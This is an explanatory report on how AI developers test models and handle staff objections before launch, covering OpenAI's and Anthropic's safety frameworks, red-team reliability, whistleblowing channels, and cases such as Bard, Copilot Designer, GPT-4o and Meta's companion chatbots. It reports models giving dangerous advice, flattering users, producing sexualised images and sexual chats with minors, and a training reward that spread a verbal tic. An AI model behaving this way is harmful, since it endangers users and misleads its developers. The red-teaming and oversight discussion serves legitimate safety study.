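Employees sometimes use a different version of the software from the public. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming tool, to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, and users complained that the tool had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and staff use among the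 checks the bug passed. An internal-only experiment and an unrelated change to the display had made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic said users' reports allowed it to find and fix the problems. Many of its staff had been using a version meant for testing new features, and it promised that more of them would use the exact public version.

### What people notice before anyone measures it

Measurements can also miss problems, because someone must first think of what to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which no evaluation had flagged. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for the word to be included, and the check showed that its use had risen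 by 175%.

The cause was similar to that of the flattery. OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them when it trained the model for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, which then spread to answers given without it. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tried a later model, GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's programming tool. Although the fault was trivial, this time OpenAI did act on what its staff noticed, by adding an instruction to suppress the goblins.

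Testers can also provide evidence without meaning to. When outside testers got early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT in 2024, they thanked it more often, and at the end some told it "I'll miss you". A feedback form would not have included a question about this. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the new voice prompted OpenAI's first study of the chatbot's effect on users' emotional well-being.

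Measurement is better than staff testing at catching small, evenly spread losses. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code to keep its messages short, after several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations that found nothing wrong. It later ran a broader set, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, a difference few people could notice in a day's work.

### Why a unanimous survey proves little

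The same arithmetic applies to surveys in which employees judge what a model can do, such as the survey of 16 staff that Anthropic relied on for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose that a company picks 16 people at random from a large research staff, and all of them say that a model could not replace a junior researcher. The 3/n shortcut is slightly off for so few answers, but solving (1 − p)^16 = 0.05 directly gives 17%. This means that up to about one in six of the wider group could disagree, and a sample of 16 would still have at least a 5% chance of being unanimous. A single dissenter among the 16 would raise the limit to about 26%.

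Random error may be a smaller problem than bias and ambiguity. Employees who own shares in the company have a financial interest in an answer that lets the model ship, while those who helped build it may be proud of it, which could push them the other way. The question also leaves unclear whether the model would have to replace a junior researcher today or after three months of building tools around it, and with how much supervision. Two people with the same experience of the model could honestly give opposite answers, and a tally would record this as a disagreement about the model.

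Follow-up interviews can clear up such misunderstandings, but they need to cover everyone. If a manager questions only the three people who gave the inconvenient answer, and two of them reconsider, the share of dissenters falls from 19% to 6%. The other 13 may have misread the question too, but nobody will have asked them. A company can reduce these problems by fixing the wording and the pass mark beforehand, having someone outside the product's management collect the answers, and publishing both the original and revised answers.

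### How far red-teamers agree, and how they work

Research on red teams gives some idea of how reliable trained human judgment is. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of models' answers on a five-point scale. Their agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.799 overall, but across models it ranged from 0.818 for GPT-4o to 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Most disagreements were at the bottom of the scale, over whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, so they matter less for safety than the lowest figure suggests.

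One strict rater can change a test result. *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a study of automated attacks across languages and countries, compared an AI judge's verdicts with those of two human coders per country, chosen for their language skills and cultural familiarity. On one measure, agreement was 0.962 for the American sample and 0.650 for the Indian one. A single cautious coder caused the gap. When the researchers lowered the score that counted as a successful attack from 4 to 3, agreement on the Indian sample rose to 0.985. Both samples were small, but readers still need to know the cutoff behind any failure rate a company reports. Standards for choosing raters are also missing, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study whose participants mostly trusted human judgment over automated scoring.

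Working conditions affect what red-teamers look for. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who do or oversee red-teaming at technology companies, contractors and universities in China. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Testing often began after the product was finished and just before its release. Few drew on research about users, and the participants gave vague answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. One man at a social media platform described a team of four who divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Another, at a contractor, said managers at first liked his team's fabricated disaster reports as promotional material, but then angrily ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win", he said, meaning the defenders. Seventeen people recruited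 through social networks and personal contacts are not a representative sample of red-teamers, especially those at the large American developers, but a company could check its own red team for these weaknesses.

Testing can also harm the people who do it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that playing a malicious character for hours differs from viewing disturbing material, as content moderators do. They cite earlier research in which red-teamers reported nightmares, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own conscience. But red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positively about their tasks, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes psychological research on the subject as still limited.

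*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists protections for testers, including content warnings, breaks, and letting them opt out or choose topics they can tolerate. These protections are reasonable, but they can leave gaps in testing. If every tester avoids the same subject, such as child abuse or suicide, the company will record no failures there simply because nobody looked. The company therefore needs to track which subjects its testers decline and find willing, well-supported specialists to cover them.

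## Who decides on a launch, and through which channels can staff object?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a model. A committee of senior staff advises, and the board can overrule the decision. An employee who thinks the launch is a mistake cannot veto it, but she can ask for a summary of the test results, pass on evidence, and report the company if she believes it has broken its own rules. Anthropic gives larger roles to a named risk officer and an oversight trust. Most other developers leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

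### The launch decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure. It covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, it defines two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

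Staff first run automated evaluations, which they can repeat for every new model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group may conclude that the model has not reached a threshold, or ask for deeper tests, which can include consulting human experts. If the model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the launch could lead to severe harm, how well the safeguards work against each, how much risk remains and any notable limitations of the evidence.

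The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or conclude that the safeguards are too weak and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The chief executive or the designated person can accept or reject the group's advice, and can accept any remaining risk. They can also decide without the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". They appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experienced members. But they also mean that a member who repeatedly recommends delaying launches soon needs to be reappointed by the people who decide on those launches.

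Only the board can overrule them. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". The framework does not require the committee to approve each launch in advance. Committee members have no particular reason to ask for a disputed test result unless someone tells them about it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, leaves this arrangement in place and refers readers to the 2025 document for details. It also gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of the most serious risks in Europe.

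In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company had found that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. Changes to the framework are decided in the same way as launches: the Safety Advisory Group gives advice, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The executives whom the framework restrains can therefore change it, unless the board stops them.

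They also control the budget for carrying out the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Staff who ask for more safeguards may therefore be asking for a lot of money as well as time.

The staff who supply the evidence have changed too. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The entry does not report that OpenAI abolished the Safety Advisory Group, which is a separate body.

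*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes safety reviews as a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. The board's committee oversees the process. Reviewers may take their conclusions to the Safety Advisory Group, but this step is optional, so an employee cannot insist on it.

### What an OpenAI employee can ask for

Any OpenAI employee may request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though the company can withhold highly sensitive information. If the summary is detailed enough, a tester can learn from it whether her finding reached the group. OpenAI also promises to keep a record of the reports the group received, its decision and its reasons.

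The framework gives staff no right to attach a dissent to the group's papers, speak to its members or make them reconsider. A determined employee could still use its promise that, if OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, the company will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Suppose the Safeguards Report for a High model states that attackers get past its biological safeguards in 1 of 100 attempts, and a tester finds a wording that works in 30 of 100. She cannot order a review, because OpenAI judges whether her evidence is reasonable. But she is disputing a specific claim that others can check by repeating the test, and if OpenAI ignores her report, she can argue that it has broken a promise.

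The tester whose chatbot recommended an adult dose of paracetamol for a toddler is in a weaker position. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but its categories are cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Wrong medical advice could kill many people one at a time without fitting any of these categories.

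OpenAI says it has other safety measures for less severe harms. For the paracetamol case, the more relevant commitment is its May 2025 promise to let testers' judgment block a launch. The Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, predates that promise and does not give individual testers this power. Someone who objects to a chatbot's manner or medical advice therefore depends on how product managers apply the May promise.

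A competitor's release can also weaken an employee's objection. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm what happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. An employee could still object that OpenAI had not met these conditions, but it would no longer be enough to argue that the safeguards were weaker than those OpenAI once promised.

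### Anthropic's risk officer and trust

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision about a model's risk. The company has revised the rules around this officer several times in 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Since version 3.0 took effect in February, Anthropic has published Risk Reports that assess the danger from all its released models together, along with plans that set out detailed safety goals.

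Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that oversees Anthropic's public mission, may request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the Trust regularly (Anthropic, 2026). An outside reviewer could find a problem that managers had missed or played down. These powers let the Trust examine the company's reasoning, but they do not extend to ordinary employees.

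The Trust has a say in going ahead in one situation, when Anthropic justifies a model partly by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to a world in which competitors have already released similar models. Both the board and the Trust must then approve, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. An employee who thinks the company is using its competitors as an excuse could try to reach either body.

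Staff testers join after an earlier review, which takes place before a model is deployed internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on this review. An objection at that point could keep a dangerous model away from employees' computers and files. Acting on the same objection later would disrupt the hundreds of colleagues using the model for their daily work.

How much an objector can demand also depends on whether the policy requires executives to act or lets them choose. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic clarified that it can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even when the policy does not require it. Executives can therefore pause over a concern that no rule covers. But if they hear the concern and decide to continue, the employee cannot say they broke the policy, because it left that decision to them.

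### How much the other developers commit to

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared these with the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and six other developers. They drew 65 weighted criteria from established practices in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, then scored every company on every criterion, with a quotation and a reason for each score.

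Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, which means that much of the gap comes from things at least one AI company already does.

The median score was 20% on governance, which includes decision-making, internal challenge, audits, board oversight and risk culture. A company that combined the best practices would have scored 75%. Companies could close much of this gap without a scientific breakthrough. For instance, naming the person who decides on a launch is easier than predicting what a future model will be able to do.

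Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% because they mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check a launch decision without reporting to the people who made it.

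Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities). In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) list it among the bodies that could use an outside reviewer's findings to make decisions. They also note that Meta, like OpenAI, defines acceptable risk partly by comparing it with what competitors have released. A manager at either company could therefore answer a staff objection by pointing to another developer's model.

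Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure what a company has written down, which may differ from what it does, and depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. Executives at a company with a vague document may still listen carefully to testers. But an employee cannot know this before joining, and if the executives change, she has no written promise to hold the new ones to.

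### Following a report through the company

A tester usually raises a concern with her manager first. This is often the fastest route, because the manager may be able to delay a feature or assign an engineer that day. It is also the route most affected by pressure to launch on time, because the launch date may be the manager's own target. The safety team is under less of that pressure and can repeat her test to see whether the problem is real. If the team agrees with her, it can add her evidence to the material for the launch decision.

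The next step is the formal channel, OpenAI's published Raising Concerns Policy. Any employee may use it to report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework or a problem with how the company is carrying it out. OpenAI promises to track and appropriately investigate these reports, and to take proportionate corrective action if they prove correct. The framework itself contains no deadline for the investigation, no appeal process, and no promise to tell the employee the result.

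The content of an employee's objection matters more than how strongly she states it. If someone gave the Safety Advisory Group false test results, she has a possible violation to report. If the group saw accurate results and the chief executive accepted the remaining risk, the framework allows that decision, even if she thinks it reckless. She may still complain, but an investigator who finds that everyone followed the rules could close the case without asking whether the model was safe. Even a launch that bypassed the group might not be a clear violation, since executives can decide without it.

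OpenAI has a separate procedure for safety incidents, meaning harmful or dangerous events that a model has caused or nearly caused. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the company may learn of an incident from employees' reports, automated monitoring, users' complaints or the press. Staff assess how serious it is, alert the right teams, look for the cause and determine whether the law requires OpenAI to notify the authorities. If a model attacks a real computer system during testing, the employee testing it should probably report an incident as well as object to the launch, because the incident procedure requires others to act. The procedure is less useful for a danger that she can only predict.

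Anthropic posted a new version of its policy on reporting violations and preventing retaliation in March 2026, a month after releasing it to staff. The company said the new version expanded the reporting channels and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who is unsure whether something breaks a rule can then ask about it instead of accusing colleagues or staying silent.

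An earlier compliance review gives examples of what such an inquiry might cover. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It had also replaced the tasks specified for another test without updating the policy, which was ambiguous on this point. Some evaluations had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one field staff had not designed the tests to establish a safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

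The company responded partly by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, on the grounds that the old deadline encouraged rushed work. That may have been sensible, since a better test three days late can be more useful than a poor one on time. But it also means that when an employee correctly reports a broken rule, the company may respond by loosening the rule.

### What anonymity can hide

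Companies can offer a hotline or web form that does not ask for a name, and California law requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous internal channel. An employee's identity may still be easy to guess. If an anonymous report quotes unpublished results from an evaluation that only eight people worked on, their manager can infer that one of the eight probably wrote it, and will probably first suspect anyone in the group who objected at a recent meeting.

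She can reduce this risk by leaving out details, but the details make the report credible. An investigator can do little with "The medical answers are unsafe." If she included the twenty wordings she tried and the six dangerous replies, he could reproduce the fault in an hour, but he could also find her test session. A company can help by letting the investigator send questions to an anonymous reporter and by making sure he does not work for the manager concerned. It can also keep the test logs from managers during the investigation.

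The number of reports a hotline receives is a poor measure of whether it works. A year without any may mean that staff saw nothing wrong, raised problems with their managers, or did not trust the hotline. A rise in reports may mean that the products have become more dangerous or that employees have become more confident about reporting. To tell these explanations apart, a company needs to know what happened to the concerns staff raised elsewhere and how many people had concerns but chose not to raise them.

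### Europe's risk-culture measures

The European Union has tried to describe a working system in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most powerful models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One measure in its safety chapter commits signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of how to recognise one.

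Several examples concern objections directly. In these examples, staff can challenge decisions about the gravest risks, and those who assess these risks are independent enough to be unbiased. Anonymous surveys find that employees know the reporting channels and feel comfortable using them. Employees use the channels, and the company acts on their reports. It reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for example by publishing it. It does not retaliate against those who give the authorities information about such risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

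These are better signs than a hotline alone because they include what happens after someone uses it. They are examples, and the Code does not require a company to show all of them. It also does not give an individual employee a veto over a launch.

A survey's overall results can also hide the answers that matter most. In a company of 2,000 people, 99% could say they felt comfortable raising concerns while all 20 members of the red team said they did not. Publishing each team's results would reveal the problem, but it would also tell the red team's manager how every member had answered. An outside surveyor could review each team's results and warn the board without sharing the figures.

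### Why staff hold back

Homewood and colleagues examine a related remedy: reviews in which an outside firm checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews by the time of the study. Research on auditing suggests these reviews can reveal problems hotlines miss. Employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and some tell reviewers things they have not told senior managers.

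Others keep quiet or alter what they say. Homewood and colleagues give psychological, organisational and legal reasons for this self-censorship. Employees may fear retaliation from colleagues as well as managers, or believe that speaking up will change nothing. They may also want to protect their pay. One study they cite found that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. At an AI company, that reward could be a successful launch or a rise in the share price, so an employee who reports a problem may cost everyone on her team money.

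If a review shows that managers knew of a possible harm and did nothing, a court could later treat this as evidence of negligence, so the company's lawyers may prefer that some concerns are never written down. Employees may worry that talking to an outside reviewer would breach their confidentiality agreements.

Most of this evidence comes from other workplaces, so it cannot show how many people at AI companies stay silent. However, in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, told the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

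Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews whose anonymity employees can trust, and strong protection for whistleblowers. They also want managers to explain exactly what staff may tell a reviewer, which would be easy and would immediately remove one reason for silence. Their proposal to pay bonuses for compliance and penalise violations is riskier, because if a team loses its bonus whenever someone reports a violation, its members have one more reason not to report it.

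The design of the review also determines whether employees get a chance to speak. In the simplest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, reviewers look only at documents about how the company intends to govern itself, such as published policies and organisation charts. In a more ambitious version, they also read internal reports and interview staff. Only the second version gives reviewers much chance of learning that a launch committee received a trimmed summary, because an organisation chart would not show that.

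An auditor who wants to keep a large client may be too lenient, although a firm whose business depends on its reputation also has a reason to protect it. The large accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews but have little experience with the most advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR understand the models but had not carried out such a review. Homewood and colleagues propose combining the two.

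In a compliance review, even a competent reviewer with full access can establish only whether the company followed its safety framework. A separate kind of review would have to establish whether the framework was good enough. If the framework does not cover medical advice, the company could still receive a clean report even if the tester with the paracetamol answers spoke freely to the reviewer and proved everything they said.

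## What happened when staff objected and the product launched anyway?

In the five cases below, employees warned that a product or a testing programme was unsafe, and the company went ahead anyway. It usually had a commercial reason, such as responding to a rival's product or meeting a release date. The companies later did part of what the objectors wanted, sometimes within days and sometimes only after something had gone badly wrong. Most of the evidence comes from leaked messages, anonymous employees and lawsuits, and the companies dispute much of it.

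### Google Bard, 2023

When Google employees tested Bard in early 2023, one wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". Bloomberg saw screenshots of the discussion and spoke to 18 current and former workers for its investigation, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

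In February a Google employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. The group had no authority over the launch, and we don't know how many of them thought Google should hold Bard back.

In March, two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles, formally objected to the release of Bard. They believed the chatbot was not ready despite its safeguards, and their risk evaluation recommended blocking the release. Two people gave this account to The New York Times, whose report Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. They also said that Jen Gennai, the group's director, removed the recommendation and played down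 the severity of the risks.

Gennai told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Google should proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the analysis. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she sent the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

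Much of this is compatible with her critics' account, since an editor can add risks to a list and still make each one sound milder. In the statements the two news organisations published, Gennai does not deny removing the recommendation. If she did remove it, the senior leaders may have approved the launch without knowing that two reviewers wanted to stop it.

The reviewers were also working against a decision Google's leaders had largely made already. In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, the leaders declared a "code red". According to employees, the leaders reasoned that the public might forgive the faults of products Google called experiments. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, then met the executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai told her staff that Walker had described AI as the company's priority, asked the executives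 for their concerns and urged them to "get in line". Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

Google scores its products on their readiness for release, and Gennai herself suggested accepting lower scores in some areas. She told her group that child safety still required 100%, but she thought 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

Employees also told Bloomberg that managers had instructed safety and ethics staff not to obstruct or try to kill the new AI tools. Two said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products, though they were required in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children's products. A product team could therefore avoid many objections by not asking for a review.

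Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates, which would mean the objectors influenced the form of the launch. But according to the employees, Google's leaders had chosen the "experiment" label in December, so it cannot have been a response to the evaluation in March. Some employees disagreed with the reviewers and thought the safety checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

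Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Neither news report describes anyone hurt by its advice on flying or diving. The testers had good reason to object, because they had shown that Bard could give dangerous answers. Their messages do not show how often the public would receive such answers or act on them.

Microsoft had launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine six weeks earlier, despite similar warnings. In 2022, ethicists and other employees had written that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said experts from across the company had worked on Bing and made it more accurate by linking it to search results.

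In a March 2023 email, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long term simply because it started first. That reasoning is stronger for faults a company can correct after launch, such as a chatbot's tone, than for harm it cannot undo, such as a diving accident.

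### Microsoft's image generator, 2023 to 2024

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft who did not work on the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The product was already public, so he was asking Microsoft to withdraw it. He also claimed that Microsoft and OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model produces the images, had known about the problems before its release in autumn 2023.

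Jones found more than 200 images he considered concerning, according to *A Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive*, a CNN report published by WHDH. Some came from innocent requests. When he typed only "car accident", the tool sometimes added a sexualised woman to the picture. Others showed violence or teenagers drinking and taking drugs. Jones also objected that Microsoft was marketing the tool as safe for children.

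Jones reported the problems inside Microsoft in December 2023 and said the company told him to take them to OpenAI, which did not reply. On 14 December he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. His manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded its removal, and he reluctantly deleted it. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says he did so on the understanding that he would get an explanation, which he never received despite asking repeatedly. Jones later said he still did not know whether Microsoft had passed the letter to OpenAI's board.

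He also contacted Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and Copilot Designer's senior managers. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington, Microsoft's home state. He asked the government to create a way for employees of AI companies to report risks without fear of retaliation, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3 safety*.

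On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers. He asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to market it only to adults. He also wanted the board to investigate how the company handled reports about its AI products. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, reported that the FTC confirmed receiving his letter but would not comment further.

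Microsoft first responded publicly that the techniques Jones had shared "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products, as quoted in Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*. This may be true of the flaw he reported in December, but it does not address the complaint in his March letter. If someone types "car accident" and gets a sexualised image, the filters have failed even though the user wasn't trying to bypass them.

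In March, Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's effort and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones said he had already spent three months trying to get the company to address the problems.

By 8 March, two days after his letters became public, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he had used, including "pro choice" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. The tool also refused to draw children with assault rifles, but it still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company constantly monitors and adjusts its filters, but the timing suggests that publicity led to the changes after three months of internal reports had not.

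Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT used the same underlying model as Microsoft's tool but would not produce the same harmful images, because OpenAI had added its own safeguards. Microsoft could therefore have reduced the problem without waiting for a better model. Josh McDuffie, an artist, complained too. He said he had spent weeks reporting another way to get gruesome pictures out of Microsoft's tool and had received no answer.

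### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI's safety staff complained about the time allowed for testing GPT-4o before they knew whether the model had a fault. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its then-new Preparedness Framework, an earlier version of the rules that now govern its launches. Three people told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. According to the Post's report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

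Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited staff to a party to celebrate the model. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and said, "We basically failed at the process."

A member of the team that ran the tests gave the Post a different account, also anonymously. He agreed that the company had shortened the timetable for the tests, but said a week was enough to complete them. In April, he had anticipated the problem and agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the evaluations and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

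The fallback plan partly answers the complaint about the party, since OpenAI could have had something to celebrate even if the new version failed. It also made bad news easier for testers to report, because the company could still keep its launch date. But the plan depended on finding any serious problem within the week. The team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group beforehand that it would have limited time to review the results.

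OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively inside and outside the company, had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. The testing team member recalled, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

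Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their son's suicide. They allege that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The Post had earlier reported complaints and a compressed schedule, but not that Altman had refused a request for more time. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death.

Even if the allegation is true, a longer test might not have prevented the harm. The tests squeezed into that week were for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass them, and a second week of the same tests would probably have revealed little about how the chatbot treats a suicidal teenager over several weeks. Raine also died almost a year after the launch, after OpenAI had updated the model several times. More time for broader red-teaming might have helped, but only if someone had thought to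 test long conversations with vulnerable users.

### Meta's companion chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Meta's staff warned about a danger to children before the company's critics documented it. Meta offers AI characters that people can talk to as friends or, in some cases, romantic partners. In January 2026, the New Mexico court hearing the state attorney general's child safety lawsuit against Meta made public internal emails and messages about these characters. Reuters reported that Meta's head of child safety policy had objected in January 2024 to letting adults have romantic conversations with characters presented as under 18. He did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible".

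Other employees wanted parents to be able to switch the chatbots off. One wrote in March 2024 that they had "pushed hard" for this, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted and said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made the decision. According to other messages, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers but generally favoured looser restrictions than staff had proposed.

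These accounts of Zuckerberg's views come from colleagues, and the filing included no messages he wrote. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents to give an inaccurate picture. Lawyers do choose the messages that help their case, but Meta has the rest of the correspondence and could publish anything that shows its executives took the objections more seriously.

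Reporters had already found some of what the staff feared by the time these documents emerged. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal described sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and test accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and unrepresentative, but tightened its restrictions. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from internal guidelines that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said the passages were mistaken and removed them.

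In January 2026 Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had finished a new version with parental controls. Its staff had asked for such controls almost two years earlier.

### OpenAI's testing and the Hugging Face breach, 2026

The most recent case concerns tests inside OpenAI rather than a public launch. Two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published its report on 29 September 2026, and DT Next reprinted it as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

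The headline is slightly unfair to the executives, who heard the concern and replied, but put the schedule first. But the employees' account suggests a wider pattern. They said staff had raised concerns about testing for months and had also asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Each time, they said, the company dismissed their questions or acted too slowly.

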